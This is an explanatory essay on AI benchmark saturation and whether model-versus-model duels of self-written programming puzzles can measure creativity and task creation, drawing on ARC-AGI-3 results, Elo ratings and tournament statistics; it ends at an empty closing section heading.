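# Can evaluations designed never to saturate measure creativity and task creation in AI systems?

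## What are saturation, task creation and creativity in AI evaluation?

A benchmark is a standardized test for AI systems, made up of a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress, and the results influence both funding and research. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces two large swings in the field to single benchmarks. In 1987, the AI methods of the day did no better than simple statistics on a speech-to-text test from the US defence research agency DARPA, which contributed to a loss of funding that lasted decades. In 2012, a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a test of image classification, and the deep learning boom followed.

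Most benchmarks eventually become saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test can no longer distinguish between them. Researchers usually respond by writing a harder test, which gets expensive because few people can write questions that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) can't answer. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, offered a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributions.

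In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) propose an evaluation in which two language models take turns setting each other puzzles, so that difficulty can rise with the models' ability. They claim that this format "cannot be saturated", because a stronger model can in principle always beat the previous best, and that it tests creativity and task creation as well as problem solving. Evidence for one claim does little to support the other, because an evaluation could keep distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones forever without measuring anything that people would call creative.

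### How a benchmark saturates

Saturation long had no agreed working definition. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) propose calling a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score achievable in practice. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation. For example, a test on which the five best models all score 12% has stagnated, but it may start to rank models again when a better kind of model arrives. The definition doesn't depend on human performance, because two models can both outperform people and still differ from each other.

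To count cases they built an index from the best and the fifth-best score on each benchmark. Write these scores as fractions $s_1$ and $s_5$, and let $n$ be the number of test questions. The noise in the gap between the two scores is roughly

$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

and the index is

$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE_\Delta}\right)^2\right).$$

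The index runs from 0, when the gap is large compared with the noise, to 1, when there is no gap. On a test with 10,000 questions where the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%, the noise is about 4 points. The 2-point gap is half of that, which gives an index of 0.78, a level Akhtar and colleagues label high.

Ordinary sampling theory would divide by $n$ rather than $\sqrt{n}$, which would make the index in this example practically zero. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. When they redid the calculation with $n$, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five. So the ranking depends less on this choice than any count of saturated benchmarks does. The index also takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so it tests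 only the first condition. A benchmark that every model fails equally badly would get a high value too.

Of the 60 text benchmarks, 29 have a saturation index of 0.7 or above, including 14 at 0.9 or above. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. This trend is not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when Akhtar and colleagues fitted all the properties together. The other was size, as tests with more questions saturated less. Part of the size effect is arithmetic, because the index's formula includes $n$.

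Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age. Using open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference, and neither did generating questions from templates. Keeping the test questions secret made no clear difference either, but that result compares only four private benchmarks with 56 public ones, so it rules out very little. Akhtar and colleagues gave ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles, as an example of an expert-made benchmark that was resisting saturation. But by November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results*, the score table of the foundation behind the series, had ten entries at 98.5% on the first version and a best score of 95.8% on the second.

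Saturation can be a good sign, because if every model passes a sound test, the models have mastered the task. It is a problem when real differences between models remain but the test can no longer measure them. In that case, Akhtar and colleagues recommend continually refreshing the questions, among other measures. Having models write new puzzles in every round takes that advice almost to its limit. The 60 benchmarks can't show whether this works, since the index assumes a fixed set of questions and doesn't apply to the relative ratings a contest produces.

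### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100% in eight months

The third ARC-AGI benchmark shows how quickly a test can become saturated, and how much that verdict depends on the way the test is run. It consists of small games without instructions. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The scoring rule in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical paper, compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with a human baseline. ARC Prize took the baseline from tests with about 500 members of the public, using the median number of actions among those who finished the level. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026) that a score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline.

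The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. The best verified score was 0.51%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78% by early July, and on July 24 ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for Anthropic's model of that name. In those months, ARC Prize ran its tests with a deliberately generic harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back.

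In September, ARC Prize began reporting two kinds of score, starting with *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for all companies and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own memory features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. The table combines ARC Prize's published scores with those in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's results for the year.

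| Model | Provider Adapter | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September) | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google, October) | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, November) | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, November) | 100% | 70.3% |

(ARC Prize lists the 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. It is presumably a Provider Adapter score, since ARC Prize describes only these two conditions and the model's Standard score is much lower.)

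*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, declared the benchmark saturated. The scores in the middle column support this, with four models within 2.5 points of each other just below the ceiling. In the last column, the same models playing the same kind of games are spread over 31 points, and the order changes, with Claude Fable 5.2 in first place. Saturation therefore depends on the running conditions as well as the test, so a score reported without its harness is incomplete.

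The ceiling also hides gains in efficiency. GPT-6 Astra, with the Provider Adapter, needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. The people who built the test capped the total score at 100%, so a successor that halved the number of actions again would score almost no higher.

ARC Prize has responded as benchmark makers usually do, by planning a new version. Faisal reports that this fourth version, planned for early 2027, will target the creation of new ideas. The research group Epoch AI lists other options in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026): add images, make the tasks much longer, accept answers that are hard to grade, or pose problems that no human expert can solve. A person still has to find or write the tasks in all of these approaches.

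### Duels and task creation

In an older arrangement, the contestants do that work themselves. According to Henniger and Poesia, mathematicians in sixteenth-century Italy made their names in public duels. Each posed a series of problems to the other, and a contestant won by solving the opponent's problems and posing ones the opponent couldn't solve. In a famous duel, Niccolò Tartaglia defeated Antonio Maria Fior, revealing that he had a general method for solving cubic equations when nobody had yet made one public.

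A duelist needs to be able to solve problems, which nearly every benchmark tests, and to invent problems for someone else to solve, which is called task creation or posing. Posing requires judging what the opponent can do, because a useful problem in a duel is one that the proposer can solve and the opponent cannot.

Henniger and Poesia want their evaluation to have three properties that they see in the duels. First, the public could check an answer without following the reasoning behind it. Anyone can confirm that 2 solves x³ + 6x = 20 by substituting it, but finding a method for all such equations is much harder. Second, contestants could make their problems as hard as they liked, provided that the problems were well defined and that they could solve their own problems. Third, a contestant gained nothing by posing a hard problem from the literature to an opponent who had memorized the literature,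 which is why Henniger and Poesia say that the duels "implicitly tested creativity".

The story of Tartaglia and Fior supports some of these properties better than others. Tartaglia's victory revealed a method of solving problems, so the story is evidence that duels test solvers, but it gives little evidence about who posed the better problems. The property that concerns creativity is an incentive to pose new problems. This incentive is weaker when the opponent knows fewer old problems, because an old problem the opponent doesn't know works as well as a new one.

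Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is both new and valuable. The question "what is 48,213,977 times 60,551,208?" is probably new, but asking it benefits nobody. A good exercise from a standard textbook is valuable but not new. Any test of creativity has to measure both newness and value. A duel directly rewards only newness, since a problem that stumps the opponent wins the point whether or not it was worth posing.

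### What a score is evidence of

Whether a duel tests creativity is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. Someone who can't park can pass a written driving exam, because the exam leaves out part of driving. A good driver who reads poorly can fail it, because it also tests reading. A test can have both faults at once, and neither can be detected from the score alone.

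AI benchmarks have the same two faults. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from the University of Oxford, uses AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, as an example of a test that misses part of the skill. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a model handles large numbers. As an example of measuring something unwanted, the review points to the 21.1% of benchmarks that require answers in a specific format, where a model can lose the mark for formatting even if its answer is right.

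It is not always obvious which extras are unwanted. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that changing two settings had tripled its scores on ARC-AGI-3 (*How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*). In ARC Prize's own tests, GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. One reading is that the generic harness had been measuring bookkeeping instead of learning. ARC Prize disagrees, at least in part, because it holds that a future general AI should manage under the Standard conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. Which side is right depends on what the ability under test includes, which is clear only if the benchmark's makers defined the ability first.

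Many AI benchmarks do not define what they measure, or define it in a way that others dispute. Bean and colleagues searched the proceedings of six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and 29 expert reviewers examined the 445 benchmark papers that met their criteria. Of these, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about four papers in ten had a definition that the field broadly shares. Of all 445 papers, 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. The label "contested" involves some judgement. On 46 papers that two reviewers coded separately, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The percentages are therefore approximate, though a modest error in them would not change the overall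 finding much.

Creativity is one of the words that cause this trouble. The introduction to *The Token Games* links it to the duels through the incentive to avoid known problems, but doesn't define it. The score could have both of the driving exam's faults. It may leave out value, for the reason already given, and it may also reflect problem-solving ability. A proposer earns the point only if its own solution is correct and the opponent finds none, so a model that can solve more problems than its rivals has more to choose from that meet both conditions.

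## How does a duel of self-made puzzles work, and what did it find?

In *The Token Games*, every problem is a short piece of code, and a computer decides each round by running that code. No person writes the problems or judges the answers, so a duel is cheap to run and its score is hard to dispute. However, a model can pose only problems that can be written as short pieces of code.

### Programming puzzles

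The puzzle format comes from *Programming Puzzles* (Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues, 2021). A programming puzzle is a function that takes an input and returns true or false, and a solution is any input that makes it return true. One of the paper's easiest puzzles reverses the input, adds "world" to the end and checks whether the result is "Hello world". The solution is "Hello" spelled backwards, with a space in front. Another, the Tower of Hanoi, checks whether a list of moves transfers a stack of eight disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. That takes 255 moves. A much harder puzzle, only one line long, checks whether the input divides a given 60-digit number. Finding such a divisor requires advanced algorithms.

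The function checks the answer, so nobody has to write an answer key, and a solver gets credit even for a solution the puzzle's author never thought of. The format fits almost any problem whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly. Puzzles can express every problem in the class NP, including hard ones such as finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula.

The duel format excludes interactive problems and questions about images, natural language or common sense. A model can pose a code-breaking problem, for example, but it can't ask its opponent for a good opening line to a novel. Even if the duels test creativity, they test it only within the kinds of problems the format allows.

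Schuster and colleagues released 397 problems and tried them on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Codex solved up to 18% of them with one try each and about 80% with 1,000 tries. The researchers also gave 30 puzzles to 21 programmers. Those with at least three years of Python experience solved 26.2 on average, and those with less solved 22.9. Puzzles that took people longer also tended to take Codex more tries (a rank correlation of 0.56). This is some evidence that solving these puzzles reflects programming skill. The study doesn't provide such evidence for creating puzzles, because the participants only solved them.

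### One round

Henniger and Poesia have the models write the puzzles. In each round, one model, the proposer, thinks in private and then writes a puzzle and a sample solution. It can also add an explanation, which the opponent doesn't see. A program runs the puzzle on the sample solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm. If the puzzle's function doesn't return true, the puzzle is invalid and the opponent gets the point.

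If the sample solution works, the opponent becomes the solver. It receives the code and gives one answer, which the program checks in the same way. The proposer scores a point if the answer is wrong, and nobody scores if it is right. An answer from either model counts as wrong if it crashes the code or runs out of time.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stumped Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with a puzzle that, slightly condensed, looks like this:

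```
def mystery(x):
    return (len(x) == 3
            and x == x[::-1]
            and x.upper() != x.upper()[::-1]
            and sum(ord(c) for c in x) == 690)
```

The solver has to find three characters that read the same in both directions, but not when converted to capitals. The last line adds up the characters' numbers in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, and requires a total of 690.

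The second condition is hard to meet because capitalizing a palindrome normally gives another palindrome. Gemini answered "aǰa". Unicode has no single character for a capital ǰ, so Python writes it as a J followed by a separate accent. The capitalized string therefore has four characters, and it is no longer a palindrome because reversing it puts the accent before the J. The string also meets the condition on the sum, since its character codes are 97, 496 and 97, which total 690. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "èéè", which is still a palindrome when capitalized and has codes that total 697.

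xAI's Grok 4.20 lost a point with a puzzle that required a decimal number equal to zero whose reciprocal is negative. Its sample solution was −0.0. This makes sense on paper, because the usual standard for computer arithmetic has a negative zero, and dividing 1 by it gives minus infinity. But Python stops with an error whenever a program divides by zero, so no input can solve the puzzle.

DeepSeek V3.2 posed a puzzle that ended in a draw. It required a positive whole number that is a palindrome in both decimal and binary, is divisible by 3 and 11, isn't prime, and leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 13, plus two more conditions on the digits. Claude Haiku 4.5 found that 33 satisfies all of them. When Schuster and colleagues built their collection, they automatically tried small numbers and common strings on each puzzle to catch trivial solutions like this one. The duels have no such filter,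 so a proposer that writes a long but easy puzzle wastes its turn.

### What the models know and what they are told

In the proposer's prompt, Henniger and Poesia explain the rules and tell the proposer to make the puzzle "as hard as they can". They also tell it not to repeat puzzles from earlier in the duel, and warn it twice that a wrong sample solution brings a penalty. They don't ask for a creative, original or interesting puzzle. A model could follow all these instructions and still pose the same kind of puzzle every time with different details, or reuse one from its training data that hasn't come up in the duel.

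Henniger and Poesia rely instead on the duel's incentive to avoid known problems. Original puzzles would therefore show that the models can produce them when it helps them win, but repetitive puzzles would be weak evidence that the models can't do better, because nobody asked them to be original.

The solver's prompt is much shorter. It contains the function and a request for an input that makes it return true, and doesn't mention a game, an opponent or earlier rounds. Each model sees the duel's history only when it is its turn to propose. The history includes the code and outcomes of past puzzles, so a proposer can try something harder if the opponent solved its last puzzle. It doesn't include the opponent's private reasoning.

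Henniger and Poesia write that the history covers all previous rounds, but in their pseudocode an invalid puzzle ends the round before the program adds it to the history. If the real program works the same way, a proposer whose sample solutions keep failing gets no information about the failures and has no reason to choose easier puzzles.

### From points to ratings

The models swap roles after every round, and the one with more points at the end wins, with equal points counting as a draw. For the proposer, a round changes the point difference by +1 if the puzzle stumps the solver, 0 if the solver succeeds, and −1 if the puzzle is invalid. A harder puzzle therefore helps the proposer only if it raises the chance of stumping the opponent by more than it raises the chance of a mistake in the proposer's own solution. A model can pose trivial puzzles in every round it proposes and never lose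 a point as proposer.

Henniger and Poesia turn the results of the duels into Elo ratings, which are best known from chess. If models $A$ and $B$ have ratings $E_A$ and $E_B$, the formula for the probability that $A$ beats $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}.$$

In chess, ratings usually change after each game. Here, Henniger and Poesia fit all the ratings at once, choosing the values that make the observed results most likely. A draw counts as half a win for each side. If $w$, $\ell$ and $d$ are the numbers of duels that $A$ won, lost and drew against $B$, the fit minimizes

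$$-\sum_{(A,B)} \left[\left(w + \tfrac{d}{2}\right)\log P(A \succ B) + \left(\ell + \tfrac{d}{2}\right)\log P(B \succ A)\right].$$

Suppose only two models play, and one wins five duels, draws four and loses one. It gets credit for seven wins and the other for three. The fitted gap is then $400 \log_{10}(7/3)$, or about 147 points.

A gap of 100 points gives the stronger model an expected score of $1/(1 + 10^{-0.25})$, or about 64%, where a draw counts as half a win. Over 100 duels, it could reach that score with 50 wins, 28 draws and 22 losses.

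Only differences between ratings have meaning, so Henniger and Poesia fix one rating by assigning 1000 to the model whose name comes first alphabetically. In the ten-model tournament below, this is Claude Haiku 4.5, which came second to last, so a rating of 1000 there is well below average. Ratings from different tournaments are not directly comparable, because the line-up and the fixed point may differ.

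### Ten models

*The Token Games* first appeared in February 2026, with a tournament of ten models and 90 duels of ten rounds each. Henniger and Poesia later updated the tournament with newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it the same size. The ten-model figures in this section come from that update. In October 2026 they published a revised version with 18 models and 918 duels of 14 rounds each.

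In the ten-model tournament, every model played every other model twice, proposing first in one duel and second in the other. Each model posed 90 puzzles in total.

| Model | Elo rating | Valid puzzles solved | Proposer win rate | Own puzzles invalid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 1167 | 97.2% | 35.6% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1129 | 89.2% | 31.1% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1100 | 93.9% | 17.8% | 5.6% |
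| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1068 | 89.3% | 12.2% | 22.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 1057 | 78.7% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1043 | 83.5% | 10.0% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1011 | 70.5% | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1007 | 69.7% | 10.0% | 32.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1000 | 78.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 992 | 74.4% | 4.4% | 25.6% |

A model's proposer win rate is the share of its rounds as proposer in which it stumped its opponent. The ratings rank the models in a similar order to several established benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.5 came first in both roles, and its 99-point lead over GPT-5.4 Mini is almost exactly the gap in the worked example.

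Small differences in the table mean little because each model played only 18 duels. For an average model, chance would typically shift the result by about 12 percentage points, or roughly 80 rating points, though draws make this somewhat smaller. GPT-5.5 is ahead of the bottom half of the table by more than that, but the 19 rating points between Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast could easily be luck.

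The ratings also ignore the margin of victory, so a duel won by one point counts as much as a duel won by five. Over the ten-model tournament, Gemini 3 Flash came seventh despite conceding 41 more points in total than it scored, the worst balance of any model, while Claude Haiku 4.5 conceded only three more than it scored and came ninth. A rating based on points would place Claude Haiku 4.5 above Gemini 3 Flash.

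### Eighteen models

For the revised version, Henniger and Poesia added more models and ran the whole schedule three times. Each model played 102 duels and posed 714 puzzles. The extra duels reduce the typical effect of chance from about 80 rating points to about 35, so the larger tournament can distinguish between models that the smaller one could not.

The outcomes of the rounds in the two tournaments were as follows.

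| Outcome | Who scores | Ten models | 18 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opponent solves the puzzle | nobody | 618 (68.7%) | 7,141 (55.6%) |
| Puzzle is invalid | solver | 147 (16.3%) | 3,621 (28.2%) |
| Opponent fails on a valid puzzle | proposer | 135 (15.0%) | 2,090 (16.3%) |

Proposers rarely stumped their opponents in both. Henniger and Poesia write that proposers in the ten-model tournament failed 82.1% of the time, but this number is the share of valid puzzles that opponents solved. If invalid puzzles also count as failures, the failure rate is 85%.

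The share of invalid puzzles was much higher in the 18-model tournament than in the ten-model one. One likely reason is that it had a wider range of models, including much older ones such as GPT-4o. As a result, more of the points went to solvers who had contributed nothing, because the proposer's own solution was wrong. These points made up 63% of the total in the 18-model tournament, compared with 52% in the ten-model one.

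Henniger and Poesia consider this one of the format's strengths, because a good proposer has to know the limits of its own ability, which is a useful skill to measure. But a high rating can then come from careful checking as well as from ingenious puzzles, and we can't tell which from the rating alone.

The proposer win rate better measures how well a model poses puzzles. In the larger tournament, GPT-5.4 stumped its opponents in 60.4% of its rounds as proposer, while its successor, GPT-5.5, did so in only 38.2%. The other 16 models had an average proposer win rate of about 12%. Together, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 posed about a third of all the puzzles that stumped an opponent. GPT-5.5 had looked like the best proposer in the ten-model tournament because that tournament included GPT-5.4 Mini but not the full GPT-5.4.

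With 714 puzzles per model, the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is far too large to be chance, so a newer model doesn't necessarily stump its opponents more often. GPT-5.4 may still not have written better puzzles, because a solver can fail for reasons other than the puzzle's quality.

### Too easy or too ambitious

A proposer can fail to score because its puzzle is too easy and the opponent solves it, or because the puzzle is too hard and the proposer's own sample solution is wrong. Models differ greatly in which mistake they make.

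Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly wrote valid puzzles that its opponents could solve. In the ten-model tournament, only one of its 90 puzzles was invalid, and opponents solved 80 of the other 89. In the 18-model tournament, opponents solved 602 of its 714 puzzles, or 84%.

Gemini 3 Flash often attempted puzzles too complex for it to construct correctly. Of its 90 puzzles in the ten-model tournament, 40 were invalid, as were more than half of its puzzles in the 18-model tournament. One invalid puzzle scrambled an eight-character string in five stages, using multiplication, bit shifts and reordering, then compared the result with a list of eight numbers. The sample solution, "Python3!", didn't produce those numbers. To write such a puzzle, a model has to compute every stage correctly for its chosen string, because a single error can make the puzzle invalid.

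In the ten-model tournament, Gemini stumped its opponents ten times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so nine times, so Gemini's more ambitious puzzles earned it only one more point as proposer. It gave away 39 more points than Sonnet through invalid puzzles. Opponents failed on 20% of Gemini's valid puzzles, compared with 10% of Sonnet's, but Gemini produced too few valid puzzles to make up for the penalties.

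The best proposers managed, to some extent, to pose puzzles that were both valid and hard for their opponents. GPT-5.5 stumped its opponents 32 times and posed only five invalid puzzles. Avoiding invalid puzzles isn't enough on its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 posed only four, but its opponents solved all 86 of its valid ones.

### Did the puzzles get harder during a duel?

Henniger and Poesia gave proposers the history so that they could adjust the difficulty of their puzzles. A model should try harder puzzles if its opponent solves everything, and easier ones if its own solutions fail.

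To find out whether this happened in the ten-model tournament, Henniger and Poesia gave all 753 valid puzzles to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, without any history. Having the same two models attempt every puzzle separates its difficulty from the strength of its original opponent. Over the ten turns of a duel, Claude Sonnet 4.6's solve rate fell by 8.2% and GPT-5.4 Mini's by 2.1%. Henniger and Poesia suggest that the effect is stronger for weaker solvers and describe GPT-5.4 Mini as the stronger of the two. GPT-5.4 Mini was stronger in the duels, but in this retest it solved 74% of the puzzles and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 78%.

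Opponents also failed more often later in the duels. They failed on 56 of 385 valid puzzles (14.5%) in the first five turns and 79 of 368 (21.5%) in the last five. By a simple significance test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time, but the test treats all the puzzles as independent, and puzzles by the same model are not. The share of proposed puzzles that were invalid rose slightly, from 14.4% to 18.2%.

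The puzzles probably got a little harder, but the reason is less clear. The models may have adapted to their opponents, as Henniger and Poesia intended. The ban on repeating earlier puzzles could also have contributed, by forcing proposers away from their first ideas. Duels without the history would help to separate the two explanations, but the tournament had none. Each model also proposes only five times in a ten-turn duel, which leaves little time to learn about an opponent.

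### Cost and missing models

The ten-model tournament cost $190.90 in model usage fees, or about 21 cents per puzzle. The 18-model tournament cost $2,348, or about 18 cents per puzzle. Both cost far less than the $500,000 prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam, although a duel puzzle and an expert-written question are very different.

If every model plays every other, the number of duels grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Henniger and Poesia point out that they could in principle fit ratings to only some of the pairings, but they had not tested how well this works when they published the ten-model results.

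The strongest current models have not played in either tournament. The line-up doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI introduced in September 2026, a month before the revised version appeared. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra followed, as Keverenge (2026) recounts in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2.

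Adding one of these models to the 18-model tournament on the same terms would take 108 duels and cost about $280 at the average price so far. An expensive model could cost more. OpenAI charges $40 per million output tokens (the units of text that a model produces) for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), compared with $30 for GPT-5.5 in the ten-model tournament.

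## Can an evaluation be built so that it never saturates?

Henniger and Poesia claim that duels "cannot be saturated" because the ratings are relative, with no maximum, and the models write the puzzles themselves. Other researchers have tried adjustable difficulty, scores with no maximum, and problems that nobody has solved. All of these approaches remove the fixed ceiling of an ordinary benchmark, but a test can still stop separating the best systems for other reasons.

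### Adjustable difficulty and scores with no maximum

Each disk added to the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, from 255 with eight disks to more than a billion with 30. Solving the 30-disk puzzle requires no more understanding than solving the eight-disk one, but no current language model could write out a billion moves, so a model that understands the puzzle would fail along with one that doesn't.

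MirrorCode, a programming benchmark that Epoch AI built with the evaluation group METR, scales more usefully. A model gets a program's documentation and a working copy that it can run but not read, and must write new code that behaves identically. The original programs could in principle range from ten lines to tens of millions. Tom Adamczewski, who leads the work, intended the benchmark to be very hard, but models saturated many of the early tasks before its release. They could rebuild a program of 16,000 lines, which Adamczewski guessed would take an unassisted engineer several weeks. He thought that with a larger budget they would probably manage the largest programs then in the set, which had about 100,000 lines. If he is right, results on the largest programs depend partly on how much the testers spend.

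Removing the maximum score is simpler. ARC Prize could have lifted the 100% cap on ARC-AGI-3, so that models kept gaining points by using fewer actions. But every level has a shortest solution, and a player also has to use some actions to work out the rules. The best models would eventually cluster near the minimum number of actions needed, and the testers might not know what that minimum was. A score in money, such as the profit from a simulated business, has no upper limit, but a few lucky runs can dominate the average and hide real differences between models.

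### Unsolved problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a set of research problems that mathematicians have not solved. The people who contribute the problems also write programs that check proposed solutions. No model can have memorized the answers, and a correct answer is valuable in itself. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, says the slowest part is thinking of suitable problems, because they have to be unsolved, interesting and checkable by a program.

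A set of unsolved problems separates models poorly at first, since most of them score zero. Once someone publishes a solution to a problem, later models can learn it, so their results on that problem aren't comparable with those of earlier models.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems in mathematics. *Open No More*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026), reports that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given, which implies a list of more than 3,700, most of them still unsolved. But if the testers dropped the solved problems and ran the same system again, it could score close to zero on the rest, just like a model that had solved none of the 372.

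### Games written by a model

Models might be able to supply new problems if people can't do so fast enough. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 write the rules of 1,000 two-player games, and then the code to run them. For each game, they trained an opponent by having a program play against itself for a million steps. A language model's score is the share of matches it wins against these opponents.

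The resulting benchmark, gg-bench, contains the 126 games left after filtering. Verma and colleagues removed games that crashed, ran past 100 moves or took too much computing power. They also required that one trained version of the opponent beat another in more than 80% of matches, and used the loser as the benchmark's opponent, which shows that a good enough player can win. In one game, Prime Claim, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 25. A prime adds its value to the player's score, while a composite number also gives points to the rival.

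Models that answer without extended reasoning won 7% to 10% of their matches, and reasoning models won 31% to 36%. The model that had written the games, o1, scored highest, but its lead over DeepSeek-R1 was within the margin of error.

Verma and colleagues suggest that the benchmark may be "future-proof", because a better model could write a harder edition when this one saturates. As evidence, they repeated the process with the weaker GPT-4o. Only 10 of its 1,000 games passed the filters, and eight of those were nearly identical versions of tic-tac-toe. So the stronger model, o1, wrote more usable and more varied games. But the experiment didn't test whether language models find o1's games harder to win than GPT-4o's, and the argument depends on that.

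A harder game may not make a harder test. If a game is too complex for the opponent to learn in a million steps, the opponent plays badly and a language model can beat it easily. The filters also favour simple games. Filtering reduced the share of combat games from 31.1% to 9.4% and raised the share of number games from 20.3% to 36.7%.

Each edition also has a ceiling, since no model can win more than 100% of its matches. Scores from different editions are not comparable. Verma and colleagues recognize that training opponents could become a bottleneck. They suggest that language models could play each other instead, which would turn the benchmark into a contest with relative ratings.

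### How duels can stop separating models

Relative ratings have no maximum, but they depend on one model beating another. A duel is a draw if both models solve every puzzle, because neither scores, or if neither solves any, because each scores on every puzzle it poses.

Suppose that each model poses seven puzzles, as in the 18-model tournament, and that all of them are valid. One model stumps its opponent with probability $p$ on each puzzle, and the other does so with probability $q$. The probability of a draw is

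$$P(\text{draw}) = \sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{7}{k}^2 (pq)^k \,[(1-p)(1-q)]^{7-k}.$$

The table gives the results for three pairs of models. The last column is the approximate number of duels needed before the stronger model's lead is twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

| Stumping probabilities | Stronger model wins | Draw | Weaker model wins | Rating gap | Duels needed |
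| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 69.3% | 15.7% | 15.0% | 211 | 8 |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 12.3% | 81.7% | 5.9% | 22 | 170 |
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 12.3% | 81.7% | 5.9% | 22 | 170 |

If one model stumps its opponent with probability 0.02 and the other with probability 0.01, more than four in five duels are draws, even though the first model succeeds twice as often. The results are the same when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.98, although one model then solves twice as many puzzles as the other.

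Duels therefore become gradually less useful for telling two models apart, and more of them are needed to do it. Each pair in the 18-model tournament played six duels, and a duel cost about $2.56 on average. At that price, eight duels would cost about $20, and 170 would cost about $435. If both stumping probabilities near the bottom fell by another factor of ten, about ten times as many duels would be needed.

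The strongest solvers are already close to the lower extreme. In the 18-model tournament, GPT-5.4 failed on only 5 of 455 valid puzzles, and GPT-5.5 on 12 of 494. If other models learn to solve puzzles this well without getting better at posing them, most of their duels will resemble the second row of the table. Invalid puzzles still produce winners, but they may become rarer too. Only 6% of GPT-5.4's puzzles were invalid, compared with 28% across all the models.

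Chess engine matches have the same problem. The best engines play so accurately that most games between them from the normal starting position are draws. Tournament organizers therefore start games from openings that favour one side, and have each pair of engines play every opening twice, swapping colours. An engine outscores its opponent if it wins with the favoured side and draws with the other.

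An organizer of duels could handicap the models in a similar way. If the models solve every puzzle, the organizer could limit how long they think about each one. If they solve none, the organizer could allow several attempts or ban certain kinds of puzzle. This would make the duels decisive again, but the ratings would then measure a somewhat different ability, such as solving puzzles quickly. A person would also have to keep adjusting the rules as the models improved.

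### Can there always be a harder puzzle?

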